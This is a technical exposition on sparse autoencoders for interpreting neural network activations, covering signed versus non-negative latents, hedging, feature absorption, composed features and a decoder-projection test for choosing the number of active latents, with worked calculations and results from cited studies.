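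Zhu and colleagues derive the encoder of each standard SAE from one step of a sparse-coding algorithm, which projects the input onto the dictionary and then adjusts the projections u according to a penalty. An ℓ1 penalty with the condition z ≥ 0 gives max(u − λ, 0), a ReLU with an offset. Penalising the number of non-zero entries instead gives JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Allowing at most k non-zero entries gives TopK. In all three cases, the restriction z ≥ 0 is a separate assumption that sparsity does not require. For a square orthonormal dictionary, one step gives the exact solution, because ‖x − Fz‖² = ‖Fᵀx − z‖² and each coefficient can be chosen separately.

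Opposed latents appear in SAEs trained on language models. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes earlier work on Gemma 2, in which SAEs learned latents that fired on 10 to 50% of inputs. With JumpReLU or TopK, these latents formed opposite pairs, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activations. In a simplified case that the paper solves exactly, the best non-negative SAE uses one latent for a sparse variable and two latents with opposite decoder directions for a dense variable.

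### One signed feature or two opposite ones

In the identity sf = ReLU(s)f + ReLU(−s)(−f), the left side describes one feature used in both directions, and the right side describes two opposite features that never occur together. Both descriptions give the same activation vector for every input, so no amount of data could distinguish them. We cannot use the recovery theorems to choose between them either, because the orthonormal model excludes opposite features.

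Even if coefficients must be independent, two opposite features can produce the same distribution of inputs as one signed feature. Suppose f and −f are separate features with independent on/off coefficients, each present with probability 0.1. Their sum equals f in 9% of samples, −f in another 9%, and zero otherwise, which is exactly the {−1, 0, 1} law with θ = 0.18. In 1% of samples both features are present but cancel, so they contribute nothing to x.

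The decision therefore needs another criterion. One candidate is economy of description, which favours the signed feature only slightly. Identifying the active latent among 2n non-negative latents takes one more bit than identifying it among n signed ones, but the signed latent needs an extra bit for its sign, so the totals are equal. The signed feature saves space only in the dictionary, where it needs one stored direction instead of two. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that in 2,048 dimensions their signed design uses fewer parameters once about 0.3% of features belong to opposite pairs. This saving is a reason to prefer one SAE to another, but it isn't evidence about how the network represents features.

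Another possible reason for two features to share a signed latent is that their meanings are opposite. "Male" and "female" look like two ends of one scale, whereas French text and computer code may rarely occur together without being opposites. In a blinded audit of their SAEs, Wieciech and colleagues found that a judge could seldom name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent, or between pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions in a non-negative SAE. For example, one signed latent in Pythia-1B had the name "Parent Revolution" on one side and media owned by Murdoch on the other. Signed latents may often combine two unrelated features.

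How the network uses the direction is better evidence of whether it represents one signed feature or two non-negative ones. If later layers multiply f · x by a single weight, so that the two ends have opposite effects, it functions as one signed quantity. If separate neurons respond to f and −f and affect unrelated outputs, the direction is better described as two features. Cammarata's count of neurons' roles is closer to the second description because it separates positive and negative activations.

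In an intervention experiment, Wieciech and colleagues found that changing one signed latent moved the model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not give the same two-way control. This does not show that the underlying feature is signed, because if the pair were exactly opposite, adding a multiple of −f would change x identically under either description. The difference may come from learned pairs being only roughly opposite, or from how the experiment controlled them.

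### Sparse autoencoders with signed latents

AbsTopK, designed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. They compared it with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The SAEs had 16 latents per dimension, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks and eight layers, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons and tied in one.

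AbsTopK led on all eight layers in spurious correlation removal, a test in which experimenters switch off latents to remove, for example, gender bias from a profession classifier. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for TopK. However, Wieciech and colleagues left this test out of their own evaluation because of doubts raised in a 2026 audit about its reliability.

Nelson and colleagues later got a different result when they trained TopK and AbsTopK SAEs with the same recipe on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2, using 4,096 latents for 768 dimensions and k = 40. AbsTopK's reconstruction error was about 7% higher than TopK's on Pythia and about 8% higher on DINOv2. On Pythia, AbsTopK was also worse at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.330 against TopK's 0.381.

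They also tested two designs of their own, both built on AbsTopK. The iSAE adds a regulariser for overcomplete dictionaries, and the iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps that refine the activations. In the table below, "agreement" is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired latents from two training runs. It measures how stable the latents are across runs, not how close they are to the true features.

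| Method | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: agreement | Pythia: error | Pythia: agreement | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.862 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.807 |

AbsTopK's large advantage on synthetic data is unsurprising. The coefficients were symmetric, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both the positive and negative directions of the 4,096 features.

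Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their results on real activations conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. The two groups also used different models, widths and values of k, so the cause remains unclear. Any non-negative code is also a permitted signed code, so for a given dictionary and limit k, the best signed code reconstructs x at least as well as the best non-negative one. Any worse reconstruction with signed codes must therefore come from the encoder or from training.

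Interference may be part of the explanation. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, a ReLU removes the false reading of −1/2, but if latents can be negative, that reading can be mistaken for a real negative coefficient. Perpendicular features do not have this problem. The lower errors of the iSAE-ME also suggest that the one-step encoder is a bottleneck, although the iSAE-ME's dictionaries were less stable on real activations than TopK's.

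The sign-aware gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues uses thresholds instead of a fixed k. Each latent projects the input onto its own decoder direction, then outputs zero if the gate's value lies in a learned "dead zone" and a positive or negative activation otherwise. The thresholds determine only whether the latent fires and are not subtracted from its activation, which avoids the shrinkage that an ℓ1 penalty causes. On synthetic data with signed features, this SAE matched a non-negative gated SAE with twice as many latents.

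They also compared SAEs with 16,384 signed latents to SAEs with 32,768 non-negative ones, at three sites in each of the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the signed SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the non-negative one. Its proportion of dead latents, which never fire, was 35 to 82 points lower.

When the two SAEs preserved the performance of Pythia-1B equally well at its MLP output, 73% of the non-negative latents were dead, compared with 0.4% of the signed ones. The signed SAE was nominally narrower but had about 16,300 working latents, almost twice the non-negative SAE's 8,800, so these results do not show that one signed latent replaced two non-negative ones. Compared with a non-negative SAE of the same nominal width, the signed SAE explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more variance at the MLP outputs,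 but 0.6 to 0.8 points less at the attention outputs.

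## Sparse autoencoders with the wrong width or sparsity

Training an SAE requires choosing its width (the number of latents) and its L0 (the number of latents active on an input). For non-negative coefficients, the right choice is one latent per feature and as many active latents as active features. In experiments on orthonormal features, an SAE learns wrong directions if its width is too low, or if its L0 is too low or too high. If the width is too high, the extra latents can encode combinations of features.

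### One latent for two features

In the earlier experiment with one latent for two perpendicular on/off features, the latent matched f₁ when the features were independent. Chanin and colleagues also tried dependent features, keeping f₁ present in 25% of samples and varying how often f₂ occurred with and without f₁.

| Case | P(f₂), f₁ present | P(f₂), f₁ absent | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
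| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, if the penalty is low |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

Chanin and colleagues call this merging of correlated features "hedging". In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine similarity with f₂ was about a quarter of its similarity with f₁ in both the encoder and the decoder.

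A simple approximation explains the signs. Suppose the encoder reads f₁ perfectly, so that the latent's activation is 1 when f₁ is present and 0 when it is absent. The amount of f₂ in the reconstruction can then depend only on whether f₁ is present. The squared error is lowest when that amount equals the average of s₂ in each of the two situations. The decoder's offset supplies the average for samples without f₁, and the latent's direction adds the difference,

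P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁).

This is 0 for independent features, 0.2 in the hierarchical case, 0.1 for positive correlation and −0.1 for anti-correlation. It also explains why the offset pointed along f₂ with length 0.2 when the features were independent.

Raising the ℓ1 penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing for positively correlated features, but a stronger penalty did not help in the hierarchical and anti-correlated cases. If the encoder includes some f₂, the latent also fires on samples that contain f₂ alone, and the penalty discourages this. In the hierarchical case, no samples contain f₂ alone. In the anti-correlated case, the encoder's f₂ component is negative, so it never makes the latent fire more often.

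As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent. It then recovered both features perfectly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the low penalty. Correlation was therefore harmful only when the SAE had too few latents. When the features form a hierarchy, adding a second latent replaces hedging with another error, absorption.

### The best single latent

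We can calculate the best direction exactly for a simple SAE whose encoder and decoder share one unit vector w and have no offsets. Let f₁ occur alone with probability 0.3 and together with f₂ with probability 0.1, and let f₂ never occur alone. If w · x is not negative, the reconstruction is (w · x)w, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (w · x)². Its average is

E‖x‖² − wᵀMw, with M = E[xxᵀ].

The error is lowest when w is the top eigenvector of M, the second-moment matrix. In coordinates along f₁ and f₂, M has rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Its largest eigenvalue is about 0.43, with eigenvector

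w ≈ (0.96, 0.29),

which is 17° away from f₁. The next table compares the errors.

| Sample | Probability | Error if w = f₁ | Error if w ≈ (0.96, 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The correct latent reconstructs three quarters of the non-zero samples perfectly but misses f₂ completely on the rest. The tilted latent makes a small error on every non-zero sample, yet its average squared error is 30% lower, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

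The loss curves that Chanin and colleagues computed for this case agree with this calculation. They considered blends αf₂ + (1 − α)f₁, rescaled to unit length, and found a single minimum between f₁ and the equal blend (α = 0.5). The eigenvector corresponds to α ≈ 0.23. When they swapped the two probabilities, so that f₁ occurred more often with f₂ than alone, the minimum stayed within that range. The eigenvector is then about (0.76, 0.65), or α ≈ 0.46. An ℓ1 penalty of 0.1 did not visibly move either minimum, and by the same calculation it should move them by less than 0.2°. For the probabilities in their hierarchical experiment, the eigenvector's component along f₂ is 0.24 times its component along f₁, close to the quarter they measured.

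The offset matters when f₂ can occur alone. M contains raw averages rather than covariances, so its off-diagonal entry is the probability that both features are present, which is positive even if they are independent. Without an offset, the best latent would therefore mix even independent features. When the features are independent, subtracting P(f₂)f₂ from every sample sets the off-diagonal entry to zero, and the SAE learned exactly this offset.

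Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, prove a related result for any number of latents. They study features of images and text with independent, very sparse coefficients, and a tied SAE with fewer latents than feature directions. The best SAE divides the directions into groups, one per latent. Each latent is the top eigenvector of its group's matrix, the sum of cᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and cᵢ is its average squared coefficient when it is present. This eigenvector is generally a blend if the features in the group overlap. Perpendicular features are themselves eigenvectors, so the latent is the one with the largest cᵢ. In this very sparse limit, a shortage of latents therefore does not make the best SAE blend perpendicular features of different strengths, as long as they occur independently.

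### Signs of hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of hedging in language models. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and then trained both the original and the enlarged SAE on the same additional 250 million tokens. If an old latent contains part of a feature that a new latent comes to represent, the old latent should lose that part. Their hedging degree is how far the old decoder directions move within the span of the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

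On the language model Gemma-2-2b, SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents had a much higher hedging degree than wider ones. The hedging degree was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In BatchTopK SAEs, a very low L0 also seemed to increase it, though far less than a narrow width did.

In one example that fits the explanation well, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. Of the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use, lost the largest component along the new direction. This looks like a hierarchical pair, because "rel" can describe other things besides stylesheets.

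However, the hedging degree may be above zero even without hedging. Activations in a language model vary more in some directions than in others, and learned latents tend to point where the activations vary most. Ordinary changes during training may therefore move old latents towards learned directions more than towards random ones. This makes the fall in hedging degree with width better evidence of hedging than the fact that it stays above zero.

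### The right width with too low an L0

An SAE with enough latents can still merge features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five orthonormal features in 20 dimensions, each present with probability 0.4, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₁, was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all the features.

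They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the true features. During training, the latents for the four features other than f₁ each gained a positive component of f₁, but no component of the other three. When the correlations with f₁ were negative instead, the latents gained negative components of f₁. The SAE started at the correct solution, so a poor starting point cannot explain these errors.

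The calculation for a single latent also applies when an SAE has a latent for each of two features but can use only one per sample. Suppose f₁ occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with f₂ with probability 0.1. With the correct directions, the SAE has to omit one feature whenever both occur, and the average error is 0.1. If the first latent tilts to (0.96, 0.29) and the SAE uses it for the samples that contain both, the average error falls to 0.07. The second latent can stay at f₂ and reconstruct the samples that contain f₂ alone.

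Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next used 50 orthonormal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations, different frequencies and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0.

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, most severely those for common features |
| 11 | all features recovered |
| 18 | many correct latents, but others mix features |

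They also built an SAE directly from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong directions had an error of 2.73.

The correct SAE does badly because it leaves out about six of the eleven active features in an average sample. The coefficients are close to 1 and BatchTopK discards the weakest, so each omitted feature adds roughly 0.8 to the squared error, nearly 5 in total. The trained SAE has the same number of active latents, but each of its directions also contains parts of features that often occur with its main feature. Its five active latents can therefore approximate more than five features.

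A low L0 early in training can leave an SAE with wrong latents even after the L0 is raised. In one experiment on the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L0 from 2 to 11 over 25,000 training steps, then trained for another 5,000. The SAE still had many wrong latents. When they started at 20 and lowered the L0 to 11, it learned the correct features. The directions that are best at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training cannot easily leave.

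### Too high an L0

At an L0 of 18, the SAE has no shortage of active latents, so it doesn't need to merge features to reduce its error. The trouble is that many wrong dictionaries now reconstruct the data just as well. For example, take two latents with directions proportional to f₁ − 0.2f₂ and f₂ − 0.2f₁. A sample that contains only f₁ has the exact reconstruction

f₁ = [(f₁ − 0.2f₂) + 0.2(f₂ − 0.2f₁)] / 0.96.

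Both activations are positive, so a ReLU permits them. This dictionary's only disadvantage is needing two active latents for one feature, which the reconstruction error doesn't penalize when the L0 is too high. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit, were less prone to this problem in the toy data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to the true value of 11.

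### The objection to sparsity–reconstruction plots

Researchers often compare SAE designs by training each at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction quality against L0. They usually prefer the design that reconstructs best at a given L0, and regard L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for the 50-feature data, with one curve for trained SAEs and another for the SAE built from the true features. Below the true L0, the correct SAE explained less variance than the trained ones. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much, although their directions bore little resemblance to any feature. A comparison at low L0 would therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that always found the true features.

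This result should not be surprising, because training at a fixed L0 minimizes error and the true dictionary is one of the candidates. If training fully succeeds, the dictionary it finds will have an error equal to or lower than the true dictionary's. The same problem affects narrow SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, where SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations raised the variance explained but made the latents slightly worse at detecting features.

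Reconstruction error is still useful despite this objection. In noiseless data, an SAE with a high error at the true L0 has missed something, and someone who wants to compress activations may not care whether the directions are the true ones. But plots of reconstruction error against L0 can't show which L0 is right, and when L0 is too low, they can rank a worse design above a better one.

### The decoder-projection test

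Choosing the right L0 without knowing the features requires a different measurement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose one based on projecting the data onto the decoder directions. For a batch of b samples and an SAE with h latents, it works as follows.

1. Subtract the decoder's offset from each sample and compute its inner product with every decoder direction, which gives bh numbers.
2. Sort these numbers from largest to smallest.
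3. Take the number in position nb as the score, where n is well above any plausible L0 but no more than about h/2.
4. Repeat for SAEs trained at different values of L0 and look for the lowest score.

If the decoder directions are the true orthonormal features and the offset is zero, the inner products equal the coefficients. With a true L0 of 11, only about 11b of them are non-zero, so the number in position 12b should be close to zero. Directions that mix features have non-zero projections on many more samples, which raises the score. The test is therefore related to searching for the directions with the most zero projections, but it tolerates small deviations from zero.

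On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 from 2 to 25, using five random seeds per value. The score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, though it changed little just above 11. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, was also lowest at 11.

Both measures benefit from the true features in these data being perpendicular. If the true features overlap, even a perfect dictionary has non-zero projections for absent features and non-zero similarities between its directions. A wrong dictionary with less overlap could then score better, so the measures may not work on language models even if they work on orthonormal data.

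### Results on Gemma-2-2b

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the projection test to SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on two layers of Gemma-2-2b and one layer of Llama-3.2-1b. For comparison, they used a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can detect known concepts from only a few latents.

In all three layers, the score rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same L0. This agreement is the main evidence that the test works on real models, because probing uses labelled concepts and doesn't depend on decoder projections.

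The results at high L0 were less consistent. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n tested. JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer had a clear minimum in that range only with n = 16,000, about half the number of latents. On layer 5, the score stayed nearly flat above the bend and reached its minimum somewhere in that flat region. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the test mainly for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low.

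Many published SAEs may not meet that standard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed openly available SAEs and found that most had an L0 below 100. However, the estimate of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of one small model, while the survey covered SAEs for various models.

Running the test also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting the L0 automatically during training to minimise the score. This worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

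### Whether there is one right L0 or width

Unlike the toy data, a real model may have no true L0 or number of features. Even if it does, there may be no single SAE setting that matches them.

In the layer 12 experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted all the decoder projections of the BatchTopK SAEs. The distribution around zero was wide at an L0 of 10 and of 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but there was also a separate hump of large projections. They suspect that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each, which may be why JumpReLU SAEs were much better at sparse probing when the L0 was high.

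The right L0 should also depend on the width. If an SAE has latents for only half of the features, its L0 should equal the number of active features in that half. So 200 to 250 is at best the right L0 for an SAE with 32,768 latents, not an estimate of how many features are active in the model.

There may be no width at which an SAE runs out of features to learn. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse a model in which the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), for some positive α. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which rules out hedging. If every feature is a single on/off direction, the best SAE with N latents represents the N most common features. Each additional latent adds a rarer feature, and the avoidable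 part of the loss falls in proportion to N^−α.

Some features may also need more than one direction. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. If common features behave like this, they can take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Giving an SAE as many latents as there are features would then not be enough to recover them all. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss.

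Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which a true dictionary size does exist. They assume that M features describe every input exactly, with at most K active at once, that small sets of features are far from linearly dependent, and that every set of K features occurs together in sufficiently varied proportions. They prove that any other dictionary that describes the inputs and meets the same independence requirement must use at least K directions for some input, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions in total. These conditions are demanding, and nobody can check them directly in a language model.

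They also prove that an SAE with too few latents can still approximately recover the most common features if its sparsity is right, no two features always occur together, and the features it omits are rare enough in total. This is compatible with hedging because hedging weakens as the omitted feature becomes rarer. In the earlier calculation, if f₁ is still present in 40% of samples but f₂ accompanies it in only 1%, the best latent is 1.5° away from f₁ instead of 17°.

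To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some latents in the smaller SAEs looked like mixtures. One fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these three topics.

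This stability suggests that many directions do not depend on an arbitrary choice of width. However, Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. The hedged latent in the calculation is 17° from the true feature, so it would count as a match for that feature.

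## When the sparsest description is not the true one

An SAE with enough latents and the right L0 can still learn wrong directions if some features tend to occur together. A dictionary that contains the sum of two such features may need fewer active latents than the true dictionary while reconstructing every input just as well. The training loss is then lower for the wrong dictionary, and more data won't correct the error.

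### A feature that never occurs alone

Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular on/off features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog". The parent, f₁, occurs alone with probability a and together with the child, f₂, with probability b. The child never occurs alone, so the only non-zero inputs are f₁ and f₁ + f₂. The true dictionary needs one active feature for the first and two for the second, which gives an average of

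a + 2b.

Now replace f₂ with the unit vector g = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each input is then a multiple of a single dictionary element, since f₁ + f₂ = √2g, and the average falls to

a + b.

This dictionary is sparser than the true one for any b above zero. An SAE that learns it exhibits absorption. Its "animal" latent does not activate when the animal is a dog, because the "dog" latent now represents those inputs by itself.

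Requiring an orthonormal dictionary rules out this solution, because f₁ and g are only 45° apart. But it still allows the true basis rotated by 45°, which consists of g and h = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The rotated basis needs one element for f₁ + f₂ and two for f₁, since f₁ = (g + h)/√2, so it uses 2a + b elements on average. This is fewer than the true basis's a + 2b when b > a. So if more than half of the animals in the data are dogs, the sparsest orthonormal basis is not the true one.

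The average ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is a + 2b for the true dictionary, a + √2b for the absorbing one and √2(a + b) for the turned basis. The turned basis now has a lower average than the true dictionary when b/a exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Dictionary | Active features, (a, b) = (0.3, 0.1) | Active features, (0.1, 0.3) | ℓ1 cost, (0.3, 0.1) | ℓ1 cost, (0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: f₁, f₂ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
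| Absorbing: f₁, g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Turned: g, h | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For a basis turned by an angle φ between 0° and 45°, the ℓ1 penalty is (a + 2b)cos φ + a sin φ. This rises from both ends of the range, so the true basis at 0° and the turned one at 45° are both local minima, and a search may stop at either. A search for one direction at a time can also settle on the wrong one. The average absolute projection is b along f₂ and a/√2 along h, so h looks sparser than f₂ once b/a exceeds 0.71.

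The independence theorem doesn't apply here, because f₂ is present only when f₁ is. The quadrant test for non-negative coefficients doesn't identify the true basis either. The inputs span only 45° of the 90° quadrant, so the observer can rotate the basis through a range of 45° without making any coefficient negative. An observer who knew that the coefficients are always 0 or 1 could identify the true basis, since it is the only orthonormal one that gives such coefficients.

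### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and produced it in a small experiment. They used four perpendicular on/off features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), without changing how often either occurred. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly, but the child's latent now output the sum of parent and child, and the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent. In the notation above, a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, so absorption reduces the average number of active latents for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

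They also proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from the true solution to the absorbing one. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and give the two latents these directions:

- the parent's latent reads f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁;
- the child's latent reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

For the input f₁ + f₂, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ is exact for every δ. The ℓ1 penalty is a + b(2 − δ), which falls as δ grows. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than 1. If we hold it to unit length, as most SAEs do, the penalty becomes a + b(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which also falls all the way to δ = 1, but the total reduction is 0.59b instead of b.

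Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect or feature strengths vary. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 on samples with both features. When the parent's strength varied, its latent had an activation of only 0.22 if both features had strength 1, and did not fire if the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A single absorbing latent cannot adjust the two strengths separately, so the parent's latent supplies the correction.

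Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They studied Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear classifiers on the model's activations for comparison. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that specific word fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of S. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

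They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts only cases in which the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Adding latents therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

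### Spare latents and "red triangles"

Independent features can cause a similar problem if the SAE has spare latents. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the ℓ1 penalty favors giving a common combination of features its own latent, because one active latent adds less to the penalty than two. The standard example is a latent for "red triangle" alongside or instead of latents for "red" and "triangle". Researchers call such directions composed features.

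*Broken Latents* (2024) describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent, perpendicular features, each present with probability 0.2. Ideally, four latents would match the features and the other four would never fire. Instead, only two never fired, one duplicated another latent, and one represented the first two features together. When both of those features were present, only the combined latent fired.

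A one-layer encoder can do this exactly. If s₁ and s₂ are the coefficients of the two features, the three activations can be

z₁ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂), z₂ = ReLU(s₂ − s₁), z₃ = √2 ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1).

Only z₁ is positive if the first feature occurs without the second, only z₂ if the second occurs without the first, and only z₃ if both occur. The two features occur together in 4% of samples, so the average number of active latents drops from 0.80 to 0.76. A second combined latent, for the other two features, would have lowered the loss again, but training left two latents dead. Training doesn't always find the sparsest solution, and here the SAE learned only one spurious combined latent instead of two.

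Till also suggested that an SAE might drop a rare feature in order to represent a common combination. Suppose an SAE has three latents for three perpendicular on/off features and an ℓ1 penalty of 0.1. Replacing the third feature with the combination of the first two lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time that pair occurs and raises it by about 0.90 each time the third feature occurs. The replacement therefore lowers the average loss only if the pair is at least 16 times as common as the rare feature. Such ratios seem plausible in language, where some features are far more common than others.

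There is some evidence of composition in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2,304 latents on the decoder directions of another SAE, which had 49,152 latents and was trained on GPT-2 small. The new SAE used about four of its latents to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

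However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' decoder directions. The network may have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to be close to those of related concepts, and decomposing the directions alone cannot rule this out.

### Composed features in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested Till's argument on the activations of a network trained to compress four inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reproduce them. Two of the inputs can be called colours and the other two shapes, and every sample contained exactly one colour and one shape. The network stored the two colours as opposite directions on one axis and the two shapes likewise on a perpendicular axis. The hidden activations were therefore the sum of two perpendicular signed features, both of which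 were always present.

In the first version, the colour and the shape in a sample always had the same strength. All five SAEs in the main run learned diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as a red triangle. Only one of the five found any of the original features. Changing the learning rate and the penalty didn't reliably help. In the second version, the two strengths were independent, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. In the third, 75% of the samples contained only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs found the original features, but many still did not.

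A commenter on the post objected that the data contained no information about which basis the experimenters had chosen. The SAEs had found four directions that described the data well, so the commenter counted the result as a success. Anders agreed that another basis could have generated the same data, but worried about language models. If an SAE has separate latents for "the" in three different contexts, it is unclear how anyone could recover a feature for "the" from them.

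The objection is correct for the first version. When the strengths are equal, all the samples lie on the two diagonals, and an experimenter could have produced the same data by starting with four diagonal features and activating one at a time. Calling the diagonals composed then describes how the experimenters wrote their program.

It is wrong for the second version. With independent strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the samples fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. The two signed coefficients are independent and not Gaussian, so the distribution determines the axes. The SAEs missed them because the ℓ1 penalty, averaged over the square, is lower for the diagonals (0.94) than for the original axes (1.00). The variance of a uniform square is the same in every direction, which contradicts another commenter's explanation that the result comes from principal components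 pointing along the diagonals.

In the third version, the penalty should favour the original features. If the network stores them in the same way, the ℓ1 penalty is 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The SAEs that still learned the diagonals were therefore probably stuck in a local minimum. The three versions failed for different reasons: the first had no unique answer, the second had the wrong objective, and the third had a training problem.

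### Is the sparser description wrong?

The absorbing dictionary in the animal example is arguably a legitimate description, since it reproduces every input with fewer active elements. We could have generated the data from it by choosing f₁ with probability a, √2g with probability b and otherwise nothing. Without assuming that features are perpendicular, we couldn't tell from the samples which of the two dictionaries generated them.

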